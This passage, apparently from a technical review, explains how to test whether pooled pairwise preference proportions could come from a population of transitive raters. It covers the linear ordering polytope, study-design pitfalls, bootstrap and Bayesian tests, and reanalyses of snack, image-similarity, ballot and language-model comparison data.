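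Arranging these seven close pairs in a circle shows why no mixture of rankings fits: 1–3, 3–4, 4–6, 2–4, 4–5, 5–7 and 3–5. A ranking reverses a pair if it puts the worse item higher. A ranking that reverses both 1–3 and 3–4 puts 4 above 3 and 3 above 1, so it also puts 4 above 1, a mistake about two items three places apart. Reversing any two neighbouring pairs on the circle, including the last and the first, leads to a mistake about items at least three places apart. A ranking with no such mistakes can therefore reverse at most three of the seven pairs.

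The rater reverses each of the seven pairs 49% of the time, for an average of 3.43 reversals. Mistakes about distant items can raise the limit of three, but only seven of these mistakes matter and each happens 1% of the time, so they raise the average limit to at most 3.07. The average number of reversals is well above that.

This rater satisfies every triangle inequality, because strong stochastic transitivity keeps S between 1 and 2 for any three items. With seven or more items, it therefore matters which inequality failed. A violated triangle inequality still rules out every population of raters who satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but a violation of a longer inequality may only mean that people find similar items hard to tell apart.

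### Failures caused by the study's design

The convexity argument requires the same population to judge every pair. Suppose instead that three different panels judge one pair each. Everyone on the first panel holds 1≻2≻3 and compares 1 with 2, everyone on the second holds 2≻3≻1 and compares 2 with 3, and everyone on the third holds 3≻1≻2 and compares 3 with 1. Every rater is transitive, but all three proportions are 1, so S is 3, which would count as overwhelming evidence of intransitive preferences under the bands above.

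Much smaller differences can matter near the limit. If the whole population would give 0.65 on all three pairs, S is 1.95. If each panel leans two percentage points further in the same direction round the circle, S rises to 2.01.

Raters can also create the problem by skipping pairs. Each of Condorcet's three raters is in the minority on one pair. If each skips that pair, the six remaining answers are unanimous on every pair and form a perfect cycle.

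Si's test therefore assumes that the pairs a person judges are unrelated to that person's preferences. Random assignment makes this true on average. It may be false in data from ordinary life, for instance if price-sensitive shoppers go to discount stores and so face different choices from everyone else. Si also averages a person's repeated judgments of the same pair before pooling, so someone who judges one pair many times doesn't count for more on that pair than on others.

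The order in which items appear can cause a failure too. Suppose raters pick whichever item comes first on a share b of occasions and otherwise follow their rankings. If the screen shows 1 before 2, 2 before 3 and 3 before 1, then

S = 3b + (1 − b)S_0,

where S_0 is the value without the bias. If all raters hold 1≻2≻3, S_0 is 2 and S is 2 + b, so any bias at all causes a failure. If S_0 is 1.5, the bias has to exceed one third.

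Picking whichever item is shown first causes a false failure only when the display order is cyclic (A before B, B before C, C before A). If the items always appear in alphabetical order, picking the first one is the same as following an alphabetical ranking, and the proportions stay in the polytope. Showing each pair equally often in both orders also prevents a false failure, because raters who pick the first item then choose each item in a pair half the time. In their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues randomised which side of the screen each gamble appeared on.

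However, balancing the order also pulls S towards 1.5, which can hide a real failure. With a bias of 30%, an S of 2.2 becomes 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 2.2, or 1.99, which passes.

### Why passing proves little

An average of points inside the polytope must lie inside it, but an average of points outside can also lie inside. If half the raters prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the other half have the opposite cycle, every pooled proportion is 1/2. S is then 1.5, as far from failure as possible, even though no rater is transitive.

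The two groups don't have to be equal in size. If everyone cycles, S is three times the share who cycle in the first direction, so the proportions pass whenever that share is between one third and two thirds. Birnbaum illustrates this with two sets of 100 response patterns whose pairwise proportions differ by at most one percentage point. In one set, 33, 33 and 34 patterns follow the three Condorcet rankings. In the other, 66 patterns are one cycle and 34 are its opposite.

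Cycles can also go unnoticed because the pooled data look orderly. In the 2020 paper, Birnbaum gives an example in which one third of people have a cycle, one third have the opposite cycle and one third have the ranking X≻Y≻Z. Two thirds of choices then favour X over Y, two thirds Y over Z, and two thirds X over Z. These proportions satisfy the triangle inequality and strong stochastic transitivity, even though two thirds of the people have cycles. Transitive raters can also hide cycles. If half the population has a cycle that totals 3 and the other half has a ranking that totals 1, the average is 2 and the population passes the test.

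Wasson and colleagues found something similar when they asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven moral principles, making 21 pairs. Each model faced six sets of scenarios in two presentation orders, and the researchers read the choice probabilities directly from the model's predictions, so the proportions had no sampling error. Only 13 of the 60 sets of proportions passed the test. But when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets of proportions, four of the five models passed, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed on all 12. Reversing the presentation order changed whether the proportions passed in 5 of 30 cases.

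Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit data that pass, but reply that their model is restrictive and fits many datasets perfectly, so any alternative has a high standard to meet. This is a good argument against a theory that predicts the same cycle for most people, because S would then be close to 3 or 0. The argument is much weaker if people have different cycles, since these tend to cancel in S however common they are. Passing also doesn't show that raters have any preferences. People who guess on every question produce an S of 1.5 too, and a quarter of their response patterns are cycles.

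For three items, the possible causes and their effects are as follows. The last column also covers larger sets of items.

| Cause | Possible values of S | Can it cause a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters hold different fixed rankings | 1 to 2 | No |
| Raters change rankings between occasions | 1 to 2 | No |
| Each rater slips equally often on every pair | 1 to 2 | No |
| Raters guess on every pair | 1.5 | No |
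| Each rater satisfies strong stochastic transitivity | 1 to 2 | Only with seven or more items |
| Transitive raters slip more often on some pairs, but never more than half the time | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes |
| Raters with no preference on some pairs choose by habit | 0 to 3 | Yes |
| Most raters have the same cycle | Above 1.5 and up to 3, or below 1.5 and down to 0 | Yes |
| Equal numbers of raters have opposite cycles | 1.5 | No |
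| Transitive raters with different preferences judge different pairs | 0 to 3 | Yes |
| Transitive raters favour the first item, and the display order runs round the circle | 0 to 3 | Yes |
| Transitive raters favour the first item, and each pair appears equally often in both orders | 1 to 2 | No |

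## Turning the inequalities into a statistical test

Even if every rater is transitive, a sample of their judgments can have an S above 2. This happens often when the true S is close to 2 and the sample is small. A statistical test determines how far outside the polytope the observed proportions must be before chance is a poor explanation.

### What the data must contain

The test needs:

- at least three items, with judgments on every pair and, for language-model responses, the same prompt throughout
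- a separate answer to each pair, not a single ranking of all the items
- random assignment of raters to pairs
- each pair shown equally often in both orders
- a rule for ties, fixed in advance.

The test needs data on every pair because the inequalities can fail only when the comparisons form a closed loop. If raters compare 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 but never 1 with 3, some population of transitive raters fits any two proportions. The pairs also need to be compared on the same prompts, because people may rank the same language models differently on different questions. If each pair is compared on its own set of prompts, transitive raters can produce a cycle, just as they can when a different panel judges each pair.

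In some interfaces, raters drag several responses into order, and researchers then split the ranking into pairs. Such data always pass the test, even if the same raters would have given cyclic answers when comparing one pair at a time.

Random assignment and balanced order prevent false failures caused by mismatched panels and by a habit of picking the first item. Si's test doesn't require every rater to judge every pair, or to judge each pair equally often.

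Counting a tie as half a win for each item has the same average effect as a coin toss, so with three items it keeps S between 1 and 2. Dropping ties can cause a false failure. Suppose a third of raters prefer 1 to 2, a third prefer 2 to 3, and a third prefer 3 to 1, and each rater sees no difference on the other two pairs. None of them violates transitivity of preference, but dropping the ties makes all three proportions 1 and S equal to 3. Counting the ties as half wins makes the proportions 2/3 and S equal to 2.

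Researchers could also keep "no preference" as a third answer and test against a different polytope. Doignon and Rexhep describe several polytopes for orders that allow ties. In a weak order, being equally good is transitive. In a semiorder, a rater may overlook two small differences that add up to a noticeable one. Counting ties as half wins is much simpler, because the inequalities for these polytopes are also hard to find, and for weak orders Doignon and Rexhep thought it infeasible to find even a restricted class of them.

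### A test by hand

Suppose 200 raters judge each of three pairs, with different raters on each pair. On every pair, 140 of them choose the item that continues the circle, so p_12 = p_23 = p_31 = 0.70 and S = 2.10. Because the three samples are independent, their variances add up:

standard error of S = √[p_12(1 − p_12)/n_12 + p_23(1 − p_23)/n_23 + p_31(1 − p_31)/n_31],

where n_12 is the number of judgments on items 1 and 2, and so on. Here this gives √(3 × 0.21/200), or about 0.056. S is therefore about 1.8 standard errors above the limit of 2. If the true value were 2, a result at least this high would occur about 4% of the time, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the proportions come from a mixture of rankings.

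With 40 raters per pair and the same proportions, the standard error is 0.126, so S is only 0.8 standard errors above the limit. An excess at least that large would occur by chance about 21% of the time.

A one-sided test is appropriate even if the researcher had no particular direction in mind. Going round the circle the other way turns S into 3 − S, so checking both directions means checking S against both limits, 1 and 2. The true S can't be close to both, so unless the sample is tiny, only one limit can produce false alarms, and the false alarm rate stays at about 5%.

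The number of judgments needed per pair for an 80% chance of detecting a failure at this level is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p_12(1 − p_12) + p_23(1 − p_23) + p_31(1 − p_31)] / (S − 2)².

| True proportions round the circle | S | Judgments per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.683, 0.683, 0.683 | 2.05 | about 1,600 |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 2.10 | about 390 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 2.20 | about 65 |

With 200 judgments per pair, the chance of detecting a true S of 2.10 is only about 55%. With 40 judgments per pair, it is about 20%, so a study of that size will usually miss a violation this small.

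### Judgments from the same raters

The calculation changes if each of 200 raters judges all three pairs. S is then the average of the raters' totals, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those totals divided by √200. Very different sets of answers can lie behind the same three proportions of 0.70:

| Raters' answers | Standard error of S | Standard errors above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% have a cycle, and 30% hold each of the three Condorcet rankings | 0.021 | 4.7 |
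| Each answer is independent of the rater's other two | 0.056 | 1.8 |
| 70% have one cycle, and 30% have its opposite | 0.097 | 1.0 |

In the last row, every rater's preferences contain a cycle, yet the test result is not significant. A researcher who knows which answers came from the same rater can choose the right standard error, but can also count the cycles directly.

Repeated judgments of one pair usually carry less information than judgments from new raters. If 20 people each judge a pair ten times and always repeat their first answer, the 200 judgments carry only as much information as 20. With proportions of 0.70, the standard error is then 0.177.

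The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples people instead of judgments. The researcher draws raters at random with replacement, keeps all of each rater's answers together and recalculates the proportions. Repeating this thousands of times gives an estimate of how much the proportions vary by chance. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye used this method for a related test of choice models in *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022). They also weighted questions unequally, which may be useful when some pairs have far more judgments than others.

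Published data don't always identify the raters. Si shows that we can still treat every judgment as coming from a different person if nobody judges the same pair twice and answers to different pairs are uncorrelated across raters. Si considers zero correlation a strong assumption, especially for pairs that share an item. Any two pairs from a triple share an item, so the assumption is doubtful whenever raters judge more than one pair from the same triple. The resulting error can go in either direction, as the table shows.

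### One distance for all the inequalities

Four items form four triples, and five form ten. Instead of testing each triangle inequality separately, researchers can measure the distance from the observed proportions to the nearest point in the polytope. The distance is zero if the proportions lie inside. Si's test statistic is

T = √N × distance,

where N is the number of raters. Multiplying by √N keeps chance variation in T at about the same size as the sample grows.

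For the proportions 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, the nearest point is 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3, where S is 2. The distance is 0.1/√3, or 0.058. Only one inequality matters here, so comparing the distance with its standard error gives the same one-sided test as before.

The harder case is a true point on an edge or corner of the polytope, where several inequalities hold with equality. Suppose two faces meet at a right angle, and sampling error is equal and independent in the two directions. If the true point is on one face and far from the other, the sample falls outside the polytope half the time and lies more than 1.645 standard errors from it 5% of the time. If the true point is on the edge, the sample falls outside three quarters of the time and lies beyond that distance about 11% of the time. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the threshold must rise to about 2.06 standard errors.

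An ordinary bootstrap doesn't find this threshold, because it treats the observed proportions as the true ones. When the true point is on an edge, the observed point typically lies about one standard error away from it, where the resampled points may cross only one of the faces, or neither. More data don't help, because the resampling error shrinks at the same rate as the observed point's distance from the edge.

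### Thresholds that allow for edges and corners

Order-constrained likelihood tests handle the problem by calculating the right threshold for each part of the boundary. The researcher finds the point in the polytope that makes the observed judgments most probable, then compares that probability with the highest probability possible without the constraint. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the unconstrained probability to the constrained one. Under the hypothesis, it follows a weighted mixture of chi-squared distributions, with weights that depend on the faces near the best-fitting point. In the example with 200 judgments per pair, the statistic is 3.05, and the probability of a result at least that large is again about 4%.

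Davis-Stober and colleagues credit Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober's 2011 paper with the first statistically adequate test of the linear ordering model on real choices. But this approach requires a list of the polytope's inequalities, which is easy to work with for five items, where there are 40, but infeasible for eight, where there are hundreds of millions.

Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, developed a test that needs only the corners. They designed it to find out whether a population of rational consumers could have produced a set of purchases, and pointed out that psychologists could use it for the linear ordering polytope. Applied to rankings, it works as follows:

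1. Find the squared distance from the observed proportions to the polytope and multiply it by the sample size.
2. Require every ranking to have at least a small weight. This shrinks the polytope towards its centre by a fraction τ. Find the point in the shrunken polytope nearest to the observed proportions.
3. Resample the data many times. Each time, take the difference between the resampled and the observed proportions and add it to the point from step 2.
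4. Measure how far each of the resulting points lies from the shrunken polytope, as in step 1. The threshold is the value that 5% of these distances exceed.

Kitamura and Stoye suggest τ = √(log n / n), where n is the smallest number of observations on any question. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) uses the same kind of formula. With 200 judgments per pair, τ is 0.16, which lowers the upper limit on S from 2 to about 1.92.

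The shrinking matters when some faces are so close to the observed point that we can't tell from the data whether the true point touches them. In the shrunken polytope, the point from step 2 lies on all of these faces, so the bootstrap accounts for them all. This tends to set the threshold too high in small samples. As the sample grows, τ approaches zero more slowly than the sampling error does, so the correction keeps working.

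Kitamura and Stoye tried the test on simulated consumers with 100 to 1,000 observations per question. When the true point lay on three faces, the test rejected it in 4% to 7% of simulations, close to the intended 5%. Without the shrinking, the test rejected too often. When the point lay on one face with others nearby, the rejection rate was 2% with 100 observations and 6% with 1,000.

They also applied the test to British household spending from 1975 to 1999. In most seven-year blocks, the estimated choices lay outside the set that rational consumers could produce, but none of these violations was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.13). A dataset that violates the inequalities may therefore offer little evidence against the model.

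Their theory is still widely used. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, calls it the established standard for random utility models and uses it to test whether single people and couples have the same preferences.

Si uses another correction, the numerical delta method, which the econometricians Han Hong and Jessie Li published in 2018. The researcher resamples raters and records how the proportions change, multiplied by √N. Call this change Z. The next step is to move the observed proportions a short way in the direction of Z and calculate

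[distance(observed + εZ) − distance(observed)] / ε.

The threshold for T is the value that 5% of these results exceed. If ε were 1/√N, the moved point would be the resampled point, as in an ordinary bootstrap. The method uses a larger ε so the moves are long enough to reach nearby faces and edges. Si tries N^(−1/3) and N^(−1/6), which are 0.17 and 0.41 with 200 raters, compared with 0.07 for 1/√N.

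Longer moves don't make the threshold too low, because the polytope is convex. Along any straight line leading out of it, the distance from it grows at a constant or increasing rate. Si proves that in large samples the false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level wherever the true point lies. Si also considers subsampling, which recalculates the statistic on many smaller samples, but proves only that it works for each true point separately, so the sample size it requires might differ greatly from one point to another.

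### How often the test detects a failure

Si checked the numerical delta method on simulated judgments of three items, with 5,000 simulated datasets for each setting. Raters' choice probabilities varied around the population average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each rater made ten judgments on randomly drawn pairs, and so usually saw each pair several times. In one version, every judgment was a fresh decision. In the other, raters always repeated their first answer to a pair. The rejection rates with the smaller ε were:

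| True S | Raters | Fresh decision each time | First answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 200 | 5% | 6% |
| 2.03 | 200 | 21% | 17% |
| 2.06 | 200 | 50% | 37% |
| 2.12 | 100 | 76% | 59% |
| 2.12 | 200 | 95% | 84% |
| 2.12 | 500 | 100% | 99% |

When the true S is at the limit of 2, the test raises about as many false alarms as it should, and inside the limit it raises almost none. With 200 raters and a true S of 1.97, it rejected 1% of the datasets in which every decision was fresh. The larger ε gave nearly the same results.

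The 84% may be too high. Raters who always repeat themselves give only one useful answer per pair, so with 200 of them and a true S of 2.12, the standard error is about 0.056. A one-sided test should then reject about 69% of the time. The same kind of calculation gives about 96% for fresh decisions, close to Si's 95%. It isn't clear why the 84% and 69% figures differ, but anyone planning a study with repeated questions should probably assume 69%.

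These simulations use only three items, and only points near the middle of one face, where a simple one-sided test would also work. They confirm that the method handles repeated answers correctly, but they don't test it on edges and corners, which the correction is meant to handle.

### Finding the distance with many items

Every bootstrap repetition requires a new distance, so the calculation has to be fast. Kitamura and Stoye listed all the corners in advance, and their largest application had 336,467 of them. Nine items already produce more than that, because each of the 362,880 possible rankings is a corner.

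Column generation, which Smeulders and colleagues used to check membership without listing every ranking, can also find the nearest point. At each step, the algorithm finds the mixture of its current rankings closest to the observed proportions. It then searches for a ranking that lies further than this mixture in the direction from the mixture to the observed point. If it finds one, it adds that ranking, which brings the mixture closer, and repeats the process. When no such ranking exists, the mixture is the nearest point in the whole polytope.

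For the proportions 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, the arrow from the nearest point has equal components on all three pairs, so the ranking furthest along it is the one with the highest total. No ranking has a total above 2, and the mixture's average total is already 2, so the algorithm stops.

Smeulders, Cherchye and De Rock (2021), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, built computational tools of this kind for Kitamura and Stoye's test. *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2018) reports that generating consumer types only when needed made far larger datasets manageable, and that British consumption data supported the model over longer periods too. To speed up computation further, Hubner offers a parallel algorithm that exploits the many zeros in the problem, and *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random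 Utility Models* (2026) replaces lists of corners with inequalities and network flows.

Kitamura and Stoye's test requires shrinking the polytope, which adds little work for rankings. Giving every ranking the same small weight adds a multiple of the centre, where all proportions are 1/2, so shrinking the polytope doesn't require listing the rankings.

### A Bayesian alternative

A Bayes factor can provide evidence for or against transitive raters, while a significance test can only provide evidence against them. The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Here, one hypothesis is that the proportions lie in the polytope, and the other is that they may lie anywhere in the cube.

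If all points in the cube are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor for the polytope against the whole cube is the polytope's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. For three items, the prior probability is 2/3. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in 140 of 200 judgments each, the posterior probability is about 5%, so the data favour the unrestricted hypothesis by roughly 15 to 1. With 28 of 40 judgments on each pair, the posterior probability is about 28% and the ratio is only 2.4 to 1.

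The same calculation limits how much evidence a pass can provide. The posterior probability can't exceed 1, so data on three items can favour the polytope by at most 1.5 to 1. Data on five items can favour it by about 20 to 1, because the polytope fills only 5% of the cube. Both limits apply when the alternative to transitive raters is a random point in the cube. Against an alternative that also predicts fairly even splits, a pass would be weaker evidence.

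*Multibridge* (Sarafoglou, Aust and colleagues, 2023) provides software that calculates such Bayes factors for constraints that order proportions, such as θ_1 < θ_2 < θ_3. The same principle applies to the triangle inequality, which limits a sum. *Checking for model failure and for prior-data conflict* uses a uniform prior only to check whether the true probabilities lie outside the permitted set. If they don't seem to, the researcher can switch to a more informative prior for the rest of the analysis.

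Bayesian methods don't solve the problem of clustered judgments. The figures above assume independent judgments, so they would be wrong for 20 raters who each answered ten times.

### Many triples and many prompts

Ten items form 120 triples. If a researcher tests each one at the 5% level, some will probably fail by chance if many of them are near the limit. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the number of tests, which works even though the triples share pairs, but it increases the number of judgments needed. Detecting an S of 2.10 with 80% power takes about 390 judgments per pair for a single triple, 740 for the ten triples among five items, and 1,100 for the 120 among ten. A single test of the distance to the polytope avoids the correction, but it doesn't show which items caused a failure.

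Looking through the triples first and testing only the most extreme also makes false positives more likely. Suppose ten triples all have a true S of 2 and a standard error of 0.056. If their estimates were independent, the largest would average about 2.09, and it would often be significant in a test that ignored how it was chosen. Si avoids this by splitting the sample, using one half to find sets of items that violate the inequalities and the other half to test them. This makes the standard error in each half about 40% larger than in the full sample. If many sets are tested in the second half, some will still show significant violations by chance.

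Language-model datasets tend to have the opposite problem, with thousands of prompts but only a few judgments on each pair. With three judgments per pair, all from different raters, the estimated S falls outside the limits on 18% of prompts if everyone guesses, and on 39% if the raters hold Condorcet's three rankings in equal shares. A large share of prompts with an estimated S above 2 or below 1 is therefore no evidence of intransitivity.

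At this sample size, the only result significant at the 5% level for a single prompt is a cycle in which all nine raters agree. Its probability is (p_12 × p_23 × p_31)³. When S is at most 2, the product is largest if all three proportions are 2/3, so the probability is at most 2.6%. Across 1,000 such prompts, transitive raters should produce no more than about 26 unanimous cycles on average. Forty would be good evidence that S exceeds 2 on some prompts, provided that different people judged different prompts. This test has little power, though, because prompts on which raters mostly agree on a ranking produce almost no cycles and lower the total.

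Averaging S over prompts makes better use of the data if the items keep their identity across prompts, for example if responses 1, 2 and 3 always come from the same three language models. Random error averages out, and a mean clearly above 2 shows that S exceeds 2 on at least some prompts, although cycles that run in opposite directions on different prompts still cancel in the mean.

If the labels are arbitrary, as with several responses from one model, the average S can't reveal intransitivity. Swapping two labels turns S into 3 − S, so random labelling pulls the mean to 1.5 whatever the raters prefer. Choosing the direction with the higher S on each prompt doesn't help, because it favours whichever direction chance has inflated. But researchers can split the judgments on each prompt, choose the direction from one part and calculate S from the rest. With transitive raters, the expected value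 on every prompt is then at most 2, and so is the expected average. The standard error should come from resampling raters, together with all the prompts they judged, because one person's habits may affect hundreds of prompts.

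## Reanalyses of pooled data from many people

Si applied the test to two experiments published in 2018. In one, by the economist John Clithero, people chose between snack foods. In the other, by Ekta Prashnani and colleagues, people judged which of two images looked more like a third. The table gives the percentage of sets of items in each experiment that break each condition.

| Data | Items in each set | Number of sets | Break strong form | Break moderate form | Break weak form | Outside the polytope |
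|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | 3 | 680 | 41.8% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Snacks | 4 | 2,380 | 85.6% | 32.4% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Snacks | 5 | 6,188 | 99.0% | 57.7% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Images | 3 | 22,400 | 29.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Images | 4 | 72,800 | 70.0% | 11.7% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Images | 5 | 174,720 | 92.6% | 24.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

A single set of scores fits the observed proportions badly, while mixtures of rankings fit nearly all of them. These are raw counts, though, and sampling error affects both results.

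### Snack foods

Clithero's 31 participants each judged all 136 pairs of 17 snacks once, giving 4,216 answers. The KitKat example is one of the triples that break strong stochastic transitivity. About 27 other triples contain a majority cycle, but none lies outside the polytope. The zeros for sets of four and five snacks add no evidence, because the triangle inequalities are the only conditions that matter for up to five items. Si did not check larger sets, where other inequalities apply.

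In one of the majority cycles, 18 of the 31 people chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, 18 chose Fruit Snacks over Reese's, and 18 chose Reese's over M&M's. S is 1.74, well within the limits. Thirty-one transitive people could produce exactly these figures if 23 of them each held one of Condorcet's three rankings and the other eight held the reverse of one of those rankings. Thirty-one people who all had cyclic preferences could also produce them, if 18 had the cycle in one direction and 13 in the other. The majority cycle may also be due to sampling chance, since people with no preference would often split 18 to 13.

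Si suggests a noisy version of Condorcet's example, with three equal groups whose members pick the snack they prefer 87% of the time. The correct figure is about 74%, because people who prefer the other snack also sometimes pick against their preference. Disagreement could still explain the cycle.

When people's tastes vary, many of them must have cycles before a triple falls outside the polytope. Every participant answered all three questions about each triple, so S exceeds 2 only if the people with a cycle that totals 3 outnumber those whose rankings total 1, with anyone who has the opposite cycle counted twice in the second group. If eight of the 31 have rankings that total 1, at least nine others must have cycles before the triple fails. Counting each person's cycles would be more sensitive, and this design allows it, but Si's test uses only the pooled proportions.

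Clithero also ran a task that provides separate evidence of disagreement. The same people said whether they preferred each of the 17 snacks to a 3 Musketeers bar, and answered each question ten times. For Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer all ten times to both questions:

| Compared with 3 Musketeers | People |
|---|---|
| Always prefer Fruit Snacks, never M&M's | 9 |
| Always prefer M&M's, never Fruit Snacks | 6 |
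| Always prefer both | 7 |
| Never prefer either | 4 |
| Any other pattern | 5 |

Si then tested whether everyone could lean the same way on each of the 17 questions and differ only in how strongly. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 3,363, and about 633 was enough to reject this hypothesis at the 0.1% level. The test treats the ten repetitions as independent, so if people remembered their earlier answers, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Still, it would be surprising if guesswork had led nine people to consistently place the two snacks on opposite sides of the bar, and six more to do so the other way round.

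This task can't test transitivity, because comparisons with a single bar never form a circle.

### How many strong violations are due to chance?

The 41.8% figure for strong stochastic transitivity probably overstates how badly a single set of scores fits the population. Suppose the true proportions are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.69, which a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. With 31 independent answers per pair, the observed proportions would break strong stochastic transitivity more than 40% of the time, because the gap between 0.6 and 0.69 is about the size of the sampling error. If everyone guessed on every pair, about 75% of triples would break the strong form and about 25% would break the weak form.

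Sets of five exaggerate the problem further, because each contains ten triples and a single one that violates the condition makes the whole set fail. The rise from 41.8% to 99% therefore doesn't mean that the scores fit larger sets worse in any way beyond this effect.

So the main evidence that Clithero's participants disagreed with one another comes from the repeated questions. The pooled counts are consistent with disagreement, but they don't show how much of the misfit it causes. Si claims that disagreement is sufficient to explain the violations, and this holds whether the violations come from real differences in taste or partly from chance.

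### Image similarity

Prashnani and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two versions of a reference image looked more similar to it. There were 40 reference images, each with 16 versions, made up of 15 distorted ones and the reference itself. This gives 120 pairs per reference and 4,800 in total. With 40 answers per pair, the dataset contains 192,000 judgments.

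The researchers originally fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version one score. Si treats the judgments as if they were preferences and interprets disagreement as people perceiving similarity differently. For example, one person may find blur more noticeable than a small rotation, and another may find the reverse.

Only 0.1% of the 22,400 triples lie outside the polytope, which after rounding means at most 33 triples. The results for larger sets give a lower bound. Each triple that fails also makes every larger set containing it fail, which means 13 sets of four and 78 sets of five. For 0.7% of the sets of five to fail, at least 15 triples must fail.

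Nearly a fifth of these triples include the undistorted reference, which makes the test easier to pass. If all workers recognise the reference as the closest match to itself, it wins every comparison, and S for the triple is 1 plus the proportion for the two distorted versions. S must then be within the limits, whatever workers think of the distortions.

Si then used sample splitting to test whether chance could explain the failures. Tests on the second half of the data rejected one set of three, 13 sets of four and 66 sets of five at the 5% level.

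Si doesn't report how many sets went into this second stage, so the expected number of false positives is uncertain. But the whole sample has 15 to 33 triples outside the polytope, and half the sample would probably have at least as many because its estimates are noisier. If 30 triples had reached the second stage with a true S of exactly 2, we would expect about 1.5 rejections by chance. With a true S of 1.95 and 20 answers per pair, the rejection rate is about 3%, so we would expect roughly one. A single rejected triple is therefore no evidence that any triple is really outside the polytope.

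The 13 rejections among sets of four and the 66 among sets of five could all come from that one triple, which belongs to exactly 13 sets of four and 78 sets of five. The test could easily have missed the other 12 sets of five because larger sets bring in more sampling error. Si doesn't list the rejected sets, so this is only a likely explanation. Either way, the rejections overlap too much to count as 80 separate findings.

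The published data also don't identify the workers. If the same workers judged many pairs, and people who notice blur on one pair also notice it on others, the test's threshold could be too high or too low.

### How many real violations could these samples hide?

Tests on individual triples have little power at these sample sizes. The chance of detecting a true S of 2.10 is about 20% with 40 answers per pair and 17% with 31. With Si's split-sample procedure, the chance is only about 10%, because a triple would have to fall outside the polytope in the first half of the sample and then give a significant result in the second.

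The counts over thousands of triples are much more informative. A triple whose true S is just above 2 should fall outside the polytope in about half of samples, and one further out should do so more often. The number of triples truly outside is therefore unlikely to be much more than twice the number observed outside. For the images, that limit is about 66 of 22,400 triples, or 0.3%. The estimate is rough because triples share pairs, but it makes widespread violations of the triangle inequality very unlikely.

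For the snacks, the same reasoning suggests that few, if any, of the 680 triples are truly outside. This conclusion is less certain because the same 31 people answered every question. Another 31 people might have different tastes, which would shift many of the triples at once.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that raters are transitive. If everyone had guessed, only about one of the 680 snack triples and six of the 22,400 image triples would have fallen outside the polytope. The participants clearly weren't guessing, since a quarter of triples would then have contained a majority cycle.

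For sets of five, weak stochastic transitivity allows 11.7% of the cube, more than twice as much as the polytope. But the polytope contains all of the snack sets and 99.3% of the image sets, compared with 73.6% and 92.7% for weak stochastic transitivity. Si concludes that disagreement explains the data better than uneven difficulty does, because a model of disagreement allows fewer possible results yet fits more of the observed ones.

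This is a fair argument against the theory that everyone shares one ranking and finds some pairs harder than others. It is a weaker argument for transitive raters, because people with a variety of cycles would tend to pass too. Si's result is also consistent with people both disagreeing and finding some comparisons harder.

### Published win matrices and the problem with ballots

A win matrix lists how often each item beats each other item. In *RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests* (2022), Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues fitted mixtures of rankings to win matrices from earlier research. Their algorithm adds rankings as needed, much like that of Smeulders and colleagues, but minimises the average absolute error over all pairs. The largest average error was about 0.001.

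That average error of 0.001 could mean that every pair is slightly off or that a few pairs are off by a lot, so it can hide a clear violation. For example, a triple with the proportions 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 exceeds the limit on S by 0.2. With 35 items there are 595 pairs, so correcting that triple would add only about 0.0003 to the average error.

If the algorithm's error is zero, it has found a population that fits, so the matrix lies in the polytope. A positive error may only mean that the search missed a useful ranking. Almanza and colleagues could rule this out for a 35-item matrix labelled SF, because the final step of the search involved only 28 of the items, few enough for an exact check. The check confirmed that no mixture fits better. This matrix therefore lies slightly outside the polytope, though the result doesn't settle whether sampling error could have put it there. For Jester,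 which has ratings of 100 jokes, the exact check would have taken too long, so the true distance may be zero.

Almanza and colleagues obtained exact fits for the matrices based on election data. Any proportions calculated from complete rankings can be fitted exactly, so if every voter ranked every candidate, these fits confirm that the algorithm works but do not test transitivity.

Many real ballots are incomplete, but they still don't provide a test of transitivity. If researchers count unranked candidates as tied for last place, with half a win each, every ballot is still an average of rankings, so the matrix must lie in the polytope. If they instead leave out pairs that a voter didn't rank, different voters contribute to different pairs, and the matrix can fall outside the polytope even though every voter was consistent. This can happen when each of Condorcet's raters skips a pair.

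Ballots are still useful for showing how easily majority cycles arise. In *On The Structure of Parametric Tournaments* (2021), Veerathu and Rajkumar examined which item wins the majority on each pair in 290 cases from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Some of the 290 contain majority cycles, as do five of the six examples they illustrate. They correctly conclude that Bradley–Terry is too simple for such data. But where the data come from ranked ballots, each voter's ranking is transitive, so the cycles come only from pooling.

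Almanza and colleagues also tested how well mixtures of rankings predict comparisons that weren't used to fit them. The mixtures did about as well as two other models, including the blade-chest model, which can reproduce any set of pairwise proportions. If many items had proportions that no mixture could produce, the blade-chest model should have predicted better, given enough data to learn them. It didn't do clearly better, which is mild evidence that such proportions are uncommon, but only for matrices that didn't come from complete ballots.

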